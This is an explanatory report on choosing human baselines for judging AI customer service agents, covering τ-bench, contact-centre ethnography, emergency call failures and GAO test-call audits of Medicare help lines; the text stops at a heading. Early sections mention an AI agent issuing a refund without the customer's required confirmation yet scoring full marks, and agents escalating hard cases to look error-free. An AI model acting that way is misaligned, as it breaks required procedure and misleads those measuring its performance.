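# The human baseline for judging AI customer service agents

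## What is being compared: AI agents, scripted workers and human baselines

An AI agent in customer service is software that talks with customers by phone or chat and can look up their records or take actions for them, such as cancelling an order or starting a refund. It runs on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. Businesses and public bodies use AI agents for work otherwise done by human service workers. People often defend AI agents by saying they do the job as well as a person would. Whether that is true depends on which person the agent is compared with, that person's working conditions, and how the performance of both is measured.

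### One refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents in a simulated online shop, and one of its tasks covers every part of the work. A customer named Mei Davis has received an order that includes a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair. She wants to return the bottle and exchange the other two items for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

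The AI agent starts with a policy document in ordinary English and a set of tools, which are small functions for reading or changing the shop's database. At each turn the language model produces either a message to the customer or a call to a tool. When it calls a tool, the shop's software runs the function and hands back the result as text. The AI agent has no other access to the database. A correct handling of the request goes like this:

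1. Identify the customer. The AI agent asks for details such as her name and postcode and matches them to an account.
2. Read the policy. The shop allows one return or one exchange for each delivered order, so she cannot have both.
3. Look up the order. The record confirms that the order has arrived and that the bottle cost $54.04.
4. Decide. The return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so her own stated preference settles it in favour of the return.
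5. Act. Once she confirms, the AI agent calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and her payment method, and the order's status changes to "return requested".
6. Explain. The AI agent gives her both amounts and tells her that the return is under way.

The shop's software catches some mistakes at the fifth step. If the AI agent enters a payment method that does not belong to the customer, the tool returns an error and makes no change. Other mistakes get through. In an airline version of the test, the free baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership level and cabin, but the AI agent enters the number of bags to charge for, and the booking tool accepts a wrong number. A service worker at a booking screen can often make the same mistake.

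Yao and colleagues score the task by comparing the final state of the database with the single correct one and checking that both amounts appear in the messages to the customer. An AI agent that broke the policy by issuing the return without asking Davis to confirm would still score full marks. They acknowledge this gap in the method. A false pass is a contact that reaches the right outcome but breaks a required procedure. Service workers also produce false passes when they skip a security question and the caller turns out to be genuine.

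### How a contact centre works

A contact centre handles an organisation's customer calls and messages in bulk. Software answers each call and assigns it to a queue based on, for example, the number the customer dialled or their choice from a recorded menu. The next free service worker on that queue takes the call.

That worker often has a script, which may be fixed wording to read aloud or a decision tree of questions. *Customer Service Representatives*, on the careers site MyFuture, describes the job as giving "basic or scripted information in response to routine inquiries". When the employer sets the words and steps in advance, the job is routinized service work. This is the part of customer service that most resembles what an AI agent does with a policy document, so it is the natural comparison. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, the typical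 entrant has a high school diploma, no earlier experience in the field and a short period of on-the-job training. The median wage in May 2023 was $19.08 an hour.

Managers track handling time, which usually covers the conversation, any time on hold and the note-keeping afterwards, and many centres set a target for the average. The target conflicts with accuracy, since stopping to check an answer makes the call longer. To counter this, employers have a supervisor or specialist listen to a sample of calls and score them, typically on a checklist. The employer chooses the sample and writes the checklist, so a high score may mean only that workers said the required phrases.

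When a call goes beyond what a service worker knows or may authorise, the worker refers it to a supervisor. The equivalent for an AI agent is escalation, which means handing the contact to a service worker. In a survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, 87 percent called it essential that companies using generative AI for service offer a way to reach a person. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or else call back, according to *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from the trade news site PYMNTS. Escalation also complicates any comparison, because an AI agent that passes on every hard case will show few errors of its own, while the service workers who receive only those cases will look worse than before.

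### Baselines and failures

A human baseline is the measured performance of people against which somebody compares an AI agent. The parity standard is the rule that an AI agent is acceptable if it does no worse than that baseline. Whether the rule holds together is a question for later, but it cannot even be applied until somebody has picked the baseline, and people who say "as good as a human" may have any of these in mind:

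- the average worker: whoever is on shift, with ordinary training and ordinary time pressure;
- the well-trained worker: an experienced person with good records and enough time;
- the worker helped by AI: a person who answers the customer with software suggesting replies;
- the worker as the script intends: an imaginary person who follows every instruction exactly;
- the service customers actually get: everything that happens to people who seek help, including calls that nobody answers.

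These baselines differ enough to change the verdict on an AI agent. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at work*, studied chat workers at a software company as the company introduced an assistant based on the language model GPT-3. The workers resolved more problems per hour with it, and the least skilled gained most. An AI agent that matched these workers before they had the assistant might fall short of them a few months later. A company's lawyers would probably choose the fourth baseline, which no worker meets on every call.

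The failure rate is the share of contacts in which something goes wrong. The failure kind is what goes wrong, such as a wrong answer, a skipped disclosure, an invented policy or a leak of another customer's data. An error profile combines the rate of each failure kind with how severe the failures are, how easy they are to catch and how correlated they are. Failures are correlated when they occur together across many contacts because they share a cause.

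Suppose two shops each give the wrong returns deadline in 2 percent of contacts. In the first, tired service workers occasionally misremember it, some saying 20 days and others 40. In the second, an AI agent misapplies one clause of the policy and gives the same wrong date to every customer who bought a sale item. The second shop could find the fault in an afternoon and correct it for everyone at once, but until it does, these customers will get the same wrong answer if they call again.

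### When nobody answers

The service customers actually get is the hardest baseline to observe, because the usual statistics obscure much of it. The telephone line of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, is unusually well documented. Callers can use automated services or ask for an employee. If the expected wait is more than five minutes, the system offers to call them back. If every queue is full, they hear a recorded message asking them to try later, and the call ends.

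The agency's inspector general audited the line in *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (SSA OIG, 2025). In the year to September 2025, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who had stayed on hold and called back another 23.8 million. About 25 million calls ended without service. Some callers hung up, missed the callback or met the busy message, while others waited for a callback that never came because the agency cancels any requests left at the end of the day. For every four calls that reached an employee, roughly three went unserved, though some of those may be repeat calls from the same person.

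*How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, published by AARP, the American association for older people, describes Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote part of Alaska who needed to change her bank details. She called the local office and the national line repeatedly without reaching a person, and she didn't receive the callback she requested. The office of one of her senators eventually resolved the problem.

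The agency's headline measure is much more favorable. The Social Security Administration (2026) announced that its average speed of answer had fallen from 34 minutes in 2024 to 8. That average counts everyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. In June 2025, callers who chose to hold waited 64.5 minutes on average, according to *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025), while the published average was 13.3 minutes. If about four callers in five count as zero, an average of 64.5 falls to about 13. The auditors found that the published numbers were accurate by the agency's own definition and that service had really improved over the year. But compared with June 2025, an AI agent that picks up at once would save a caller about 13 minutes by the published average and more than an hour by the average for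 callers who held.

Satisfaction scores have a similar gap. According to SSA OIG, 87 percent of callers who answered the agency's post-call survey said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Only callers who had spoken to an employee could take the survey, so it provides no comparable figure for the automated service and excludes the 25 million unserved calls.

A quick answer is worth having only if it is right. People may act on a confident wrong answer, whereas a busy message leaves them knowing that they still need help. Auditors have used test calls to measure how often service workers give wrong answers.

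### How widely organisations use AI agents

Official surveys mostly count firms that use AI of any kind, so they can only put bounds on the use of AI agents in customer service. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a US Census Bureau survey that ran from November 2025 and received answers from about 117,000 businesses, some 10 percent of those asked. They found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Among those firms, the most common uses were sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Customer service was one of the 15 functions the survey asked about (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*), but it was not among the top three. So at most 41 percent of AI-using firms, or about 7 percent of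 all US firms, used AI for customer service that winter, including tools that only help service workers.

The share of customers who meet an AI agent could be well above 7 percent, because large firms handle so many of the calls. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts AI use at 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in finance, information and professional services. Use has also grown since. The technology news site TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper, put the share of US businesses using AI at just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35 percent of businesses with ten or more staff used some form of AI and 18 percent used language models. Only a tenth of the businesses using AI described their use as extensive. Surveys of senior executives give much higher figures, 78 percent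 of firms in the United States and 71 percent in Britain, and the ONS attributes the difference partly to how the surveys define use.

Single organisations can move faster than the averages suggest. In April 2025 the SSA put an AI phone bot at the front of its national line, and by September automated self-service was handling 1.6 million of about 5.1 million monthly calls, according to AARP. The bot answers 74 frequently asked questions, according to SSA OIG, so it is much simpler than the AI agent in the refund example, which changes a customer's records. Many reports of "AI in customer service" do not distinguish between the two.

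Staffing figures suggest that AI has replaced some customer service workers at most. Gartner (2025) surveyed customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that 20 percent had cut staff because of AI. *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a figure of 21 percent from a later Gartner survey, but with samples of 321 and 275 people, the difference is too small to indicate a change. The average cut was 16.7 percent of the workforce over 18 months, and 7 percent of the leaders in the later survey said that their organisations had since rehired. Official data reported by the Daily Herald show that the number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, but they don't separate the effect of AI from other causes. For now, most organisations that use AI agents also employ service workers, and a customer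 may deal with either or both.

### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers who observe or interview people in contact centres can explain why service workers depart from a script, but can seldom say how often. Auditors can measure the rate with test calls, in which they pose as customers and ask questions they already know the answers to. This works well for plain facts and poorly for long or personal problems. Simulated tasks like the refund let researchers repeat a request many times to see whether an AI agent handles it consistently, but the customers are invented and the policies are simpler than real ones. In field experiments, companies assign real customers to an AI agent or a service worker, so a difference in results has a clear cause. However, the results are usually whatever the company already records, such as sales or repeat calls, and these miss wrong answers that nobody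 complains about. Case reports from courts, regulators and the press are the best source on the consequences of a serious failure and who bears them, but they can't give a failure rate because nobody reports the contacts that went well.

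## Workplace studies: what people do when they follow a script

Researchers have mostly studied how service workers use scripts by observing them. Ethnographers spend weeks or months in a workplace, talk to the people there and often learn the job themselves. Conversation analysts record calls and examine the wording, the pauses and the order of the turns. Their recordings can show when a call starts to go wrong.

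### Why employers write scripts

The sociologist Robin Leidner, in *Fast Food, Fast Talk* (1993), compared two American employers that scripted what their workers said. Leidner attended Hamburger University, where McDonald's trains its restaurant managers, and learned to sell life insurance at Combined Insurance. Its trainers coached recruits on exactly what to say, how to stand and when to make eye contact, and had them chant "I feel happy! I feel terrific!"

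Counter workers at McDonald's follow a sequence called the Six Steps, and the corporation has already decided nearly everything about how they do their tasks. *Scripted Talk*, an article in the left-leaning economics magazine *Dollars & Sense*, traces this way of working to Frederick Taylor, the engineer who broke factory jobs into small standard steps that managers designed and workers carried out. An employer that does the same with conversation can hire people with little experience, replace them quickly and expect much the same service in every branch. The article lists stress, exhaustion and very high quit rates among the drawbacks, and suggests that the benefits may be smaller than managers believe.

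Leidner found that some McDonald's workers resented their scripts, but others liked having a simpler job and some psychological protection from unpleasant customers. A worker speaking the company's words can treat an insult as aimed at the company. At Combined Insurance, the script gave salespeople an advantage by including techniques for overcoming customers' resistance, so customers had more reason to object to it than workers did. McDonald's customers, by contrast, may be glad of a routine that gets them through the queue.

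One possible human baseline is the worker who does everything the script intends, but that standard is only as good as the script. *The subterranean stream*, a study of labour in call centres, describes a market research company in New Zealand whose managers told employees to say they were calling from Australia. A worker who followed that instruction perfectly would have lied on every call.

### Feelings, speed and sabotage

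Employers script feelings as well as words. Arlie Hochschild's *The Managed Heart* (1983) introduced the term emotional labour for the effort of producing the feelings, or the appearance of feelings, that an employer pays for. Hochschild studied flight attendants, who had to make passengers feel welcome, and bill collectors, who had to make debtors feel uneasy. She distinguished surface acting, such as putting on a smile, from deep acting, in which an attendant tries to produce the feeling itself, for example by thinking of a rude passenger as a frightened child. Both take effort, so a tired worker may treat the tenth angry caller of the day worse than the first, even if both callers ask the same question.

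In a call centre the worker has to do this under time pressure. Phil Taylor and Peter Bain (1999), who studied call centres in Scotland, described the job as "an assembly line in the head", because the worker knows that another call will follow as soon as this one ends. Other researchers had compared the call centre to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Taylor and Bain thought this exaggerated how much control managers had, and pointed to workers who resisted that control.

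Marek Korczynski, another sociologist of service work, traced the trouble to employers asking for both a low cost per call and customers who feel looked after. Managers tend to see customers as a queue to get through, while service workers deal with them one at a time and may take satisfaction in solving a person's problem, even if it takes a while.

Under a strict target for handling time, workers resolve this conflict in favour of speed. A worker can meet the target by transferring a difficult caller or cutting the call off, and the statistics will show a short call, or two if the caller rings back. An employer that relies on those statistics may reward the people who give the worst service. It will also have a misleading human baseline, because its records count these failures as efficiency.

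Some workers go further and damage the service on purpose. Lloyd Harris and Emmanuel Ogbonna (2002) interviewed hospitality staff about what they called service sabotage, which included slowing down or rushing the service to suit themselves and taking revenge on rude customers. Hospitality work differs from telephone work, so these interviews can't show how common sabotage is in contact centres, but they do reveal a kind of failure that an ordinary accuracy check would miss. Workers have reason to hide sabotage, and they often aim it at a particular customer, so it isn't spread evenly across contacts as slips of memory might be.

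### A ten-minute call about toner

Most of this research concerns working conditions. Whalen, Whalen and Henderson (2002), in *Improvisational choreography in teleservice work*, complained that few researchers had looked closely at what call-centre employees do on a call. They went to a centre in the southwestern United States that sold toner, paper and other office-machine supplies. They listened in on calls, attended the company's training classes and filmed five sales workers, then went through the recordings with them.

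Their article follows one of these calls, a routine request for prices. The call sounds scripted, but the worker had no prepared wording to read. His software required him to enter information in a fixed order, and much of his skill went into working around that requirement.

The caller, Bill, works for a school board in New York and wants to know the price of ink and cartridges. The worker asks for a serial number or a customer number. Bill has only a contract number, which can't be used to look up prices. The worker takes another account number from a list of his customers propped up beside the monitor. Every Board of Education customer pays the same prices, so any of their accounts will do. He tells Bill only that he is going to pull up a "generic customer number".

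The software has no place for a caller's name until the worker has entered an account or serial number, but callers usually give their names at the start. The worker therefore writes "Bill" on a notepad, and several minutes later he glances down and uses it. He is right-handed but has taught himself to work the mouse with his left hand so that his right is free for the notepad and the number keys.

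The worker then reads Bill the prices from the screen and takes the order codes from a paper guide that the sales workers designed for themselves. One box of ink costs $108, and the price per box falls to $98 for three, $94 for five and $80 for ten. He pauses after each price, which gives Bill time to write it down and the worker time to find the next one. About four minutes into the call, while still reading out prices for Bill's first machine, he starts turning the pages of the guide to find the codes for the second. The software can hold only one model number, so he has written both on the notepad. He puts a finger on the second number to keep his place, checks it against the page and moves on to the next machine without pausing.

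A written procedure for this call might tell the worker to identify the account, look up the product and quote the price, without mentioning the list, the notepad or the finger. If it required the caller's own account number, a strict reviewer would have to score the call as a false pass, because the worker got the right price from someone else's account. The shortcut was safe only because he knew that all the school accounts had the same prices. If he had used it for a customer with a negotiated discount, he would have quoted the wrong price just as confidently.

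The centre was also a fairly good place to work carefully. Supervisors did not rigidly enforce a time limit, and they paid more attention to sales. Calls still averaged about three or four minutes, and one worker told the researchers, "I've got to get them on and off as quickly as possible". The workers had their own reasons to be quick, because they earned commission that depended largely on their team's results. Whalen and colleagues accept that other centres may be much more like an assembly line.

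### When the caller's words do not fit

Bill knew the model numbers of his machines, but many callers can only describe what has gone wrong. The worker then has to turn the description into a category that the software or the organisation recognises. Jack Whalen and Erik Vinkhuyzen examined this problem in *Expert systems in (inter)action* (2000), a study of calls about faulty copiers and similar machines. The workers had an expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge and uses it to suggest a diagnosis. Whalen and Vinkhuyzen argue that designers of such programs tended to assume that the program could hold most of the knowledge needed, leaving the worker to enter data and read out results.

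That assumption leaves out the difficult step of interpreting what the customer says. Suppose a customer says the copies are coming out dirty. Before the program can use this, somebody has to decide whether "dirty" means lines, spots or a grey background. The program's next question may then use a term the customer has never heard. Whalen and Vinkhuyzen show cases in which the workers and the program together failed to match what callers described. If the first entry was wrong, following the program's instructions exactly does not help much, and someone reviewing the record later would find every step in order.

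The same problem is more dangerous in emergency services. Police call-takers in the United Kingdom type what they learn into a form with fixed fields, including one for the type of incident. Kidnap is especially hard to categorise and to match with the right police response, according to *Communicating and categorising kidnap incidents in UK police emergency calls*.

The Emergency Medical Technician Legal Bulletin (1988) prints part of an American emergency call that later became a legal case. A woman named Rena tells the dispatcher that she has "hyperthermia", which means overheating, and is having trouble breathing. The dispatcher asks what the word was and whether she has had the trouble before. He then tells her to relax and breathe into a paper bag, an old remedy for hyperventilation, or breathing too fast. He seems to have settled on the condition that sounded most like her confused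 diagnosis, and acted on that rather than on the clear symptom she reported.

A call-taker can also ask all the usual questions and miss the danger. *Something really weird has happened* (2015) analyses an emergency call, made before a tragedy, in which the caller failed to convince the call-taker that her request was urgent. The conversation kept returning to details such as who she was, where she was and how she was involved. These were reasonable things to ask about, but together they drew attention away from the possibility that somebody was in danger. *Misplaced Mistrust* examines a call in which the call-taker came to doubt a man who was reporting a real emergency. It traces the doubt to what both of them did, including the caller's unsuccessful attempts to show that his trouble was genuine.

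These errors are quite different from misreading the script, as one worker did in a test call to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. A clearer script might have prevented that mistake. It would have helped less in the call where the caller's danger got lost among ordinary questions, because those questions were part of the problem.

### The Dallas ambulance call

The emergency call that researchers have examined most closely for this kind of failure took place in Dallas in January 1984. Park's *The simple words that saves lives* outlines it. A distressed man called because an elderly woman in her home had stopped breathing or was struggling to breathe. The nurse handling the call asked about her condition, but he became exasperated and would not answer many of the questions directly. The nurse became frustrated too, and they argued for several minutes about how ill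 the woman was before the nurse ended the call with a curt "'kay, b'bye". Thirteen minutes later the city sent paramedics, but the woman was dead.

In most emergency calls, the caller asks for help, and the call-taker asks some questions and then says whether help is coming. The questions work because both people see them as a step towards sending help. The caller in Dallas did not see them that way, according to Tanya Stivers, a sociologist whom Park interviewed. If he took them as a reason for delay, each new question would have confirmed his suspicion. Each time he withheld an answer, the nurse had less information and more questions to ask.

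Whalen, Zimmerman and Whalen (1988) argue in *When words fail*, an article devoted to this one conversation, that the caller and the nurse produced the outcome together, using the same practices that people use in any conversation. The weight of a statement depends on where it comes in the exchange and how the other person treats it. Saying that a woman can't breathe would normally settle the matter if the caller opened with it, but in the middle of a quarrel it can sound like one more attempt to win. Park's article also includes the judgement that the caller had given enough information to justify a "Marine Corps response", so the failure did not come from a simple lack of facts.

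This account is more convincing than one that blames a single callous employee, but it should not excuse the nurse entirely. The nurse, unlike the caller, handled such calls for a living, and an employer can reasonably expect someone in that job to notice when the questions have stopped working and try something else. The pattern also appeared outside Dallas. Svennevig (2012), in *On being heard in emergency calls*, traces how hostility developed across a series of calls that also ended in a death.

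### More script or less?

Two specialists in ambulance dispatching drew opposite lessons from Dallas in the same issue of an emergency services magazine. Stout (1984), in *Priority Dispatching Vs. Call Screening*, argued that nobody, not even an emergency physician, can learn enough over the telephone to decide reliably that a patient needs only a basic ambulance crew. Stout proposed giving every ambulance advanced equipment and a crew trained to use it, and sending one to every call, so that dispatchers could not send the wrong kind. Dispatchers could still send help to the wrong patient first, but only when calls outnumbered ambulances.

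Jeff Clawson, a physician whose reply appeared alongside Stout's article, wanted better scripts. He had developed question cards for dispatchers in Salt Lake City. Before then, he wrote, dispatchers had relied on "gut" reaction and were "re-inventing the wheel" every time the phone rang. One might judge a call by the emotion in the caller's voice, while another might be unable to explain the decision. The cards had dispatchers find out the main complaint, the patient's age, and whether the patient was conscious and breathing on every call. Clawson's course also taught them to ask for symptoms instead of diagnoses, which the dispatcher who heard "hyperthermia" had failed to do.

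Clawson has a point that admirers of improvisation tend to overlook: a dispatcher who departs from the questions may never learn what happened to the patient. The man selling toner could safely depart from the procedure because he knew the prices and would soon find out if he was wrong. Clawson reported that in Salt Lake City, training and the cards together allowed the fire department to eliminate 33.4 percent of its emergency responses as unnecessary, with no serious problems or complaints from citizens.

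That last claim is weaker than it looks, for a reason Stout gives in the same pages. Ambulance services that sent basic crews to less urgent cases often defended the practice by saying that hardly anybody complained. But no large service of this type had independent experts routinely checking those cases, so nobody knew how many patients had needed an advanced crew. The same doubt applies to Clawson's figures. Both writers were also promoting systems they had worked on. Clawson invented the cards, and Stout advised services that sent advanced crews to everyone. A contact centre that counts only complaints will likewise overrate its service workers, and it will hold any AI agent it compares with them to a standard the workers do not meet.

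Later studies of emergency calls suggest that a script's exact wording matters, not just how much of the call is scripted, and that script writers do not always get the wording right. In Perth, Western Australia, call-takers often changed the scripted "what happened" to "what's happened". Callers were then more likely to reply with a short report of symptoms and less likely to tell a story. The short reports were associated with slightly faster dispatch, so the change probably improved the script.

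The opening of a call can also waste time. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in emergency medical service calls* (2024) concludes that the design of the opening can cause trouble and risk the loss of critical information. In half of the calls, callers wanted to explain why they were ringing while the call-taker was still asking preliminary questions. The British Psychological Society describes another project, on delays in a multilingual ambulance call centre. The call handlers dealt well with the different languages, but they lost time when callers did not recognise the phrase "Emergency Medical Services", wanted to know who was speaking or fell into an exchange of "how are you?". The researchers replaced the opening with "Ambulance service, Simon speaking" and tried it on about 1,100 calls in one 12-hour shift.

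In both projects, the researchers found the fault by listening to real calls. Checking whether workers had followed the script could not have revealed it, because following the script caused many of the delays.

### The worker and everything on the desk

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox, had already stated the general principle that a plan leaves out the particular circumstances in which somebody will use it. This makes the plan useful in advance, but it is also a basic limitation, because the person carrying out the plan still has to deal with those circumstances. Suchman was criticizing designers of intelligent machines who treated a plan as if it were the action itself.

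Today's AI agents are much less rigid than the programs that Suchman had in mind. An AI agent can rephrase a question, remember a caller's name and cope with information that arrives in the wrong order. It would not have needed the notepad in the toner call. But it starts from the written policy and the tools its developers connect to it, which may leave out much of what service workers know. In the toner call, the written procedure might not have included the homemade guide to order codes or the fact that all school accounts had the same prices. An AI agent given only the official manual has less to work with than a new employee, who also learns from coworkers.

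Recordings of past calls fill only part of the gap. Whalen and colleagues point out that someone who only hears the toner call is in the same position as the customer and cannot tell how the worker found the answers. Developers who use recordings or transcripts to build an AI agent will capture the fluent replies but may miss the checking that made them correct.

The human baseline therefore has to describe a worker together with the script, the software, the colleagues within reach and the employer's targets. Changing any of these conditions can change the same worker's failure rate. In the extreme case, Stout's proposal, a dispatcher sends the same kind of ambulance to everyone and so never chooses the wrong kind, however poor their judgement. A company that tests service workers in a quiet room without their usual notes will probably underestimate how well they handle hard questions and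 overestimate their patience.

A description of the human baseline should also say who the workers are. London's call centres rely on highly educated workers, as the ethnographer Johanna Woydack explained in an interview with Kristina Nielsen. Her *Language management and language work in a multilingual call center* (2019) draws on long-term fieldwork at a London centre to study how it recruited and trained people to work in several languages. An English script cannot fix exactly what a worker says to a customer in Italian, so what the customer hears depends partly on how well the worker speaks Italian. A finding that an AI agent matches "call-centre staff" would therefore mean something different in that centre than in one where everybody reads the same English text.

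### How far such studies can be trusted

So few calls may not support these conclusions. The toner study covers five workers and presents one conversation. The Dallas study also presents one, which attracted attention because it went so badly. Neither study is enough to calculate a failure rate. Readers who know that a call ended in a death are also more likely to notice missed clues. Other call-takers may have had similar arguments and still sent an ambulance, but those calls rarely become the subject of an article.

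The objection has less force against the toner study, because the researchers picked that call for being ordinary. They wanted to test the common belief that routine telephone work is simple. One routine call that took considerable skill shows that the belief is sometimes wrong, but not how often, and for some jobs it may be roughly right. Many companies give more discretion to the workers who serve their most valuable customers and watch the rest more closely. Recorded calls from centres in Britain and Denmark show that employers' rules about language significantly affect what workers say. A worker with a strict script, a short time limit and a supervisor listening in has little room to improvise, which may hurt customers with unusual problems.

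The age of these studies is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a baseline today. A current system could do much of what the toner worker did by hand, such as bringing up the account and both machines before he says hello. Some service workers now also have software that suggests what to say, like the chat workers whom Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied, who were free to ignore its suggestions. This software can supply some of the knowledge that workers used to get from a homemade guide or an experienced colleague, but it also gives them another thing to check while the customer waits. A transcript of the chat doesn't show whether the worker read the suggestion carefully, corrected it from memory or pasted it in unread.

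## Test calls: how often service workers give wrong answers

Government auditors in the United States and Canada have made test calls to several help lines. Accuracy ranged from almost zero to about 90 percent, depending largely on what the auditors asked.

### Seventy calls about one woman's income

*Accuracy of Responses from the 1-800-MEDICARE Help Line Should Be Improved* (2004) reports a test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO staff called the Medicare help line 420 times in July 2004, asking each of six questions 70 times. They first drafted 20 questions on the topics that workers looked up most often, and took the answers from Medicare's website. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, confirmed the answers and supplied the script that workers should use for each question. GAO staff then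 chose six of the questions without telling CMS which, and timed their calls to match the usual traffic.

Workers gave accurate answers in 61 percent of the calls and inaccurate ones in 29 percent. In the other 10 percent, or 42 calls, the caller got no answer. Half of those calls ended at claims offices that were closed at the time. Another 16 dropped, one after 30 minutes on hold.

The easiest question was whether someone with Medigap, a private policy that supplements Medicare, could also have a prescription drug discount card. One script gave the answer clearly, and workers got it right 81 percent of the time.

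The hardest question was whether the caller's mother qualified for a $600 credit towards prescriptions. Each month she received $765 in Social Security, $250 in rent from a tenant and $70 from her late husband's life insurance, a total of $1,085. The limit for a single person was $1,048, but life insurance paid in instalments did not count, so her countable income was $1,015 and she qualified.

A worker who looked up the credit would find a script with general information, which referred to a second script listing the income to leave out. Workers gave the right answer in only 14 of the 70 calls and the wrong one in 55, generally because they went by the total. So many workers making the same mistake suggests that human errors can be correlated too.

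### Finding and understanding the script

The Medicare line had more than 670 scripts. A worker typed in keywords, picked a script from the list and read all or part of it to the caller. CMS did not require new recruits to know anything about Medicare. They had about two weeks of classroom training, took a written exam and had to handle two practice calls in a row correctly within six attempts.

GAO identified four ways workers went wrong. Some seemed not to open a script at all. In 20 calls about whether a husband should enrol in Medicare's cover for doctors' services, workers said this was a personal decision and they couldn't answer, although a script contained the answer. Others opened the wrong script, or stopped reading before they had everything they needed, as with the credit.

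The fourth problem was wording that some workers didn't understand. The text on Medicare's conditions for covering a power wheelchair mentioned "trunk strength", meaning upper-body strength. One worker told the caller that the patient needed adequate "trunk space" and, when asked what this meant, explained that the wheelchair had to fit in the patient's car. Another worker said that Medicare would cover an eye exam except for the "refraction", and admitted to not knowing what that was. A typical eye exam is a refraction, so the caller would have come away wrongly believing that Medicare covered one.

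CMS did not routinely test scripts on workers or callers before using them. It pointed out that much of the language came from leaflets it had already tested on the public, but a phrase that works in print may not work when someone unfamiliar with the subject reads it aloud. According to GAO, CMS later set up a board to review the wording, had workers comment on new scripts, and stopped transferring calls to closed offices.

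### Doctors' questions and private insurers

Another set of Medicare lines answered billing questions from doctors and other providers. Workers on these lines had no scripts for the questions that auditors asked. For GAO's *Call Centers Need to Improve Responses to Policy-Oriented Questions from Providers* (2004), auditors called 34 centres and asked four billing questions 75 times each. Of the 300 answers, 4 percent were correct and complete, 42 percent were partly correct or incomplete, and 54 percent were incorrect.

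The auditors applied a strict standard, counting an answer as correct and complete only if it included an explanation of the policy and either the right billing codes or directions for finding them. However, CMS's own specialists checked the scoring, and more than half of the answers contained an error that could lead a doctor to bill incorrectly or not bill at all.

The workers' reference material was poor. When auditors asked how to bill for treatment by therapy students, workers referred them to 13 different sources, 12 of which were wrong or incomplete. The thirteenth included the exact question in a Q&A list, but part of the answer was elsewhere in the document, so a worker who accurately read out the listed answer would still have misinformed the doctor.

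Scripts probably explain part of the difference between 4 percent here and 61 percent on the other line. The billing questions were also much harder, so the two tests can't show how much the scripts helped.

These questions were also rare. CMS estimated that workers received about 500,000 of them in a year, out of more than 21 million inquiries. Most callers wanted something simple, such as the status of a claim, and an automated system handled over half of all inquiries. A phone line like this could have a low overall failure rate even if it almost never gave doctors full answers to their billing problems.

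Private companies did no better in the one comparison available. In 2006, GAO staff tested the call centres of ten of the largest insurers offering Medicare drug plans. They reached a worker in 864 calls and got an accurate and complete answer in 294 of them (34 percent), according to Drug Topics' *GAO faults drug plan sponsor call center responses*.

### What the agencies objected to

CMS accepted the recommendations of the help-line audit but disputed the scoring. It argued that an incomplete answer is not an inaccurate one, and that workers should judge how much a caller wants to know. This objection is reasonable for some tests but weak for this one. Four of the six questions had single-part answers, which could not be incomplete. On the wheelchair question, the auditors required workers to say that a doctor must prescribe the chair and that the patient pays a share of the cost. That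 share was at least $1,000, so a caller who heard only that Medicare covers wheelchairs could face a large unexpected bill.

CMS also said that a new law had brought 3.8 million calls in May 2004 alone, when it had planned for about seven million in the whole year, and that it had hired and trained hundreds of workers in a hurry. This is a good defence of the workers. It also means that the 61 percent comes from a time when many of them were new, and a more experienced workforce might have done better.

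GAO warned against applying its results to all calls. Its average gives each question equal weight, though real callers ask some far more often than others. Without the question about the credit, accuracy rises from 61 to 69 percent. Among calls that got an answer, accuracy is 68 percent.

GAO's *Communications to Beneficiaries on the Prescription Drug Benefit Could Be Improved* (2006) reported on 500 calls that auditors made about Medicare's new prescription drug benefit, asking each of five questions 100 times. Workers answered accurately and completely in 67 percent of the calls and inaccurately in 18 percent. The day after the audit appeared, the White House's *Setting the Record Straight* (2006) called the test "fundamentally flawed". It argued that the callers were not real patients and so had no Medicare number to give when workers asked for one. It also said that the results were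 three months out of date and that Medicare's own monitoring showed 93 percent accuracy.

The point about Medicare numbers mainly affects one question, which asked for the cheapest plan covering a given list of drugs. Workers answered it correctly in 41 of 100 calls. In 35 others, they said they could not answer without personal details. The auditors scored these replies as inappropriate, not inaccurate, so the White House was right that these workers did not give out wrong information. But the workers could have looked up the answer without a Medicare number, and CMS said it had told them so. A son calling on his father's behalf might not have the number. Excluding those 35 calls would raise overall accuracy only to 72 percent and still leave about 90 calls with wrong answers.

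A single test measures accuracy at only one time, so tracking changes requires repeating it with the same questions. The rise in correct answers on the Medicare line from 61 percent in 2004 to 67 percent in 2006 doesn't show that the line improved, because the questions were different. GAO's *Callers Can Access 1-800-MEDICARE Services* (2008) examined the line's waiting times and management but did not test accuracy.

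### Two audits of Canada's tax line

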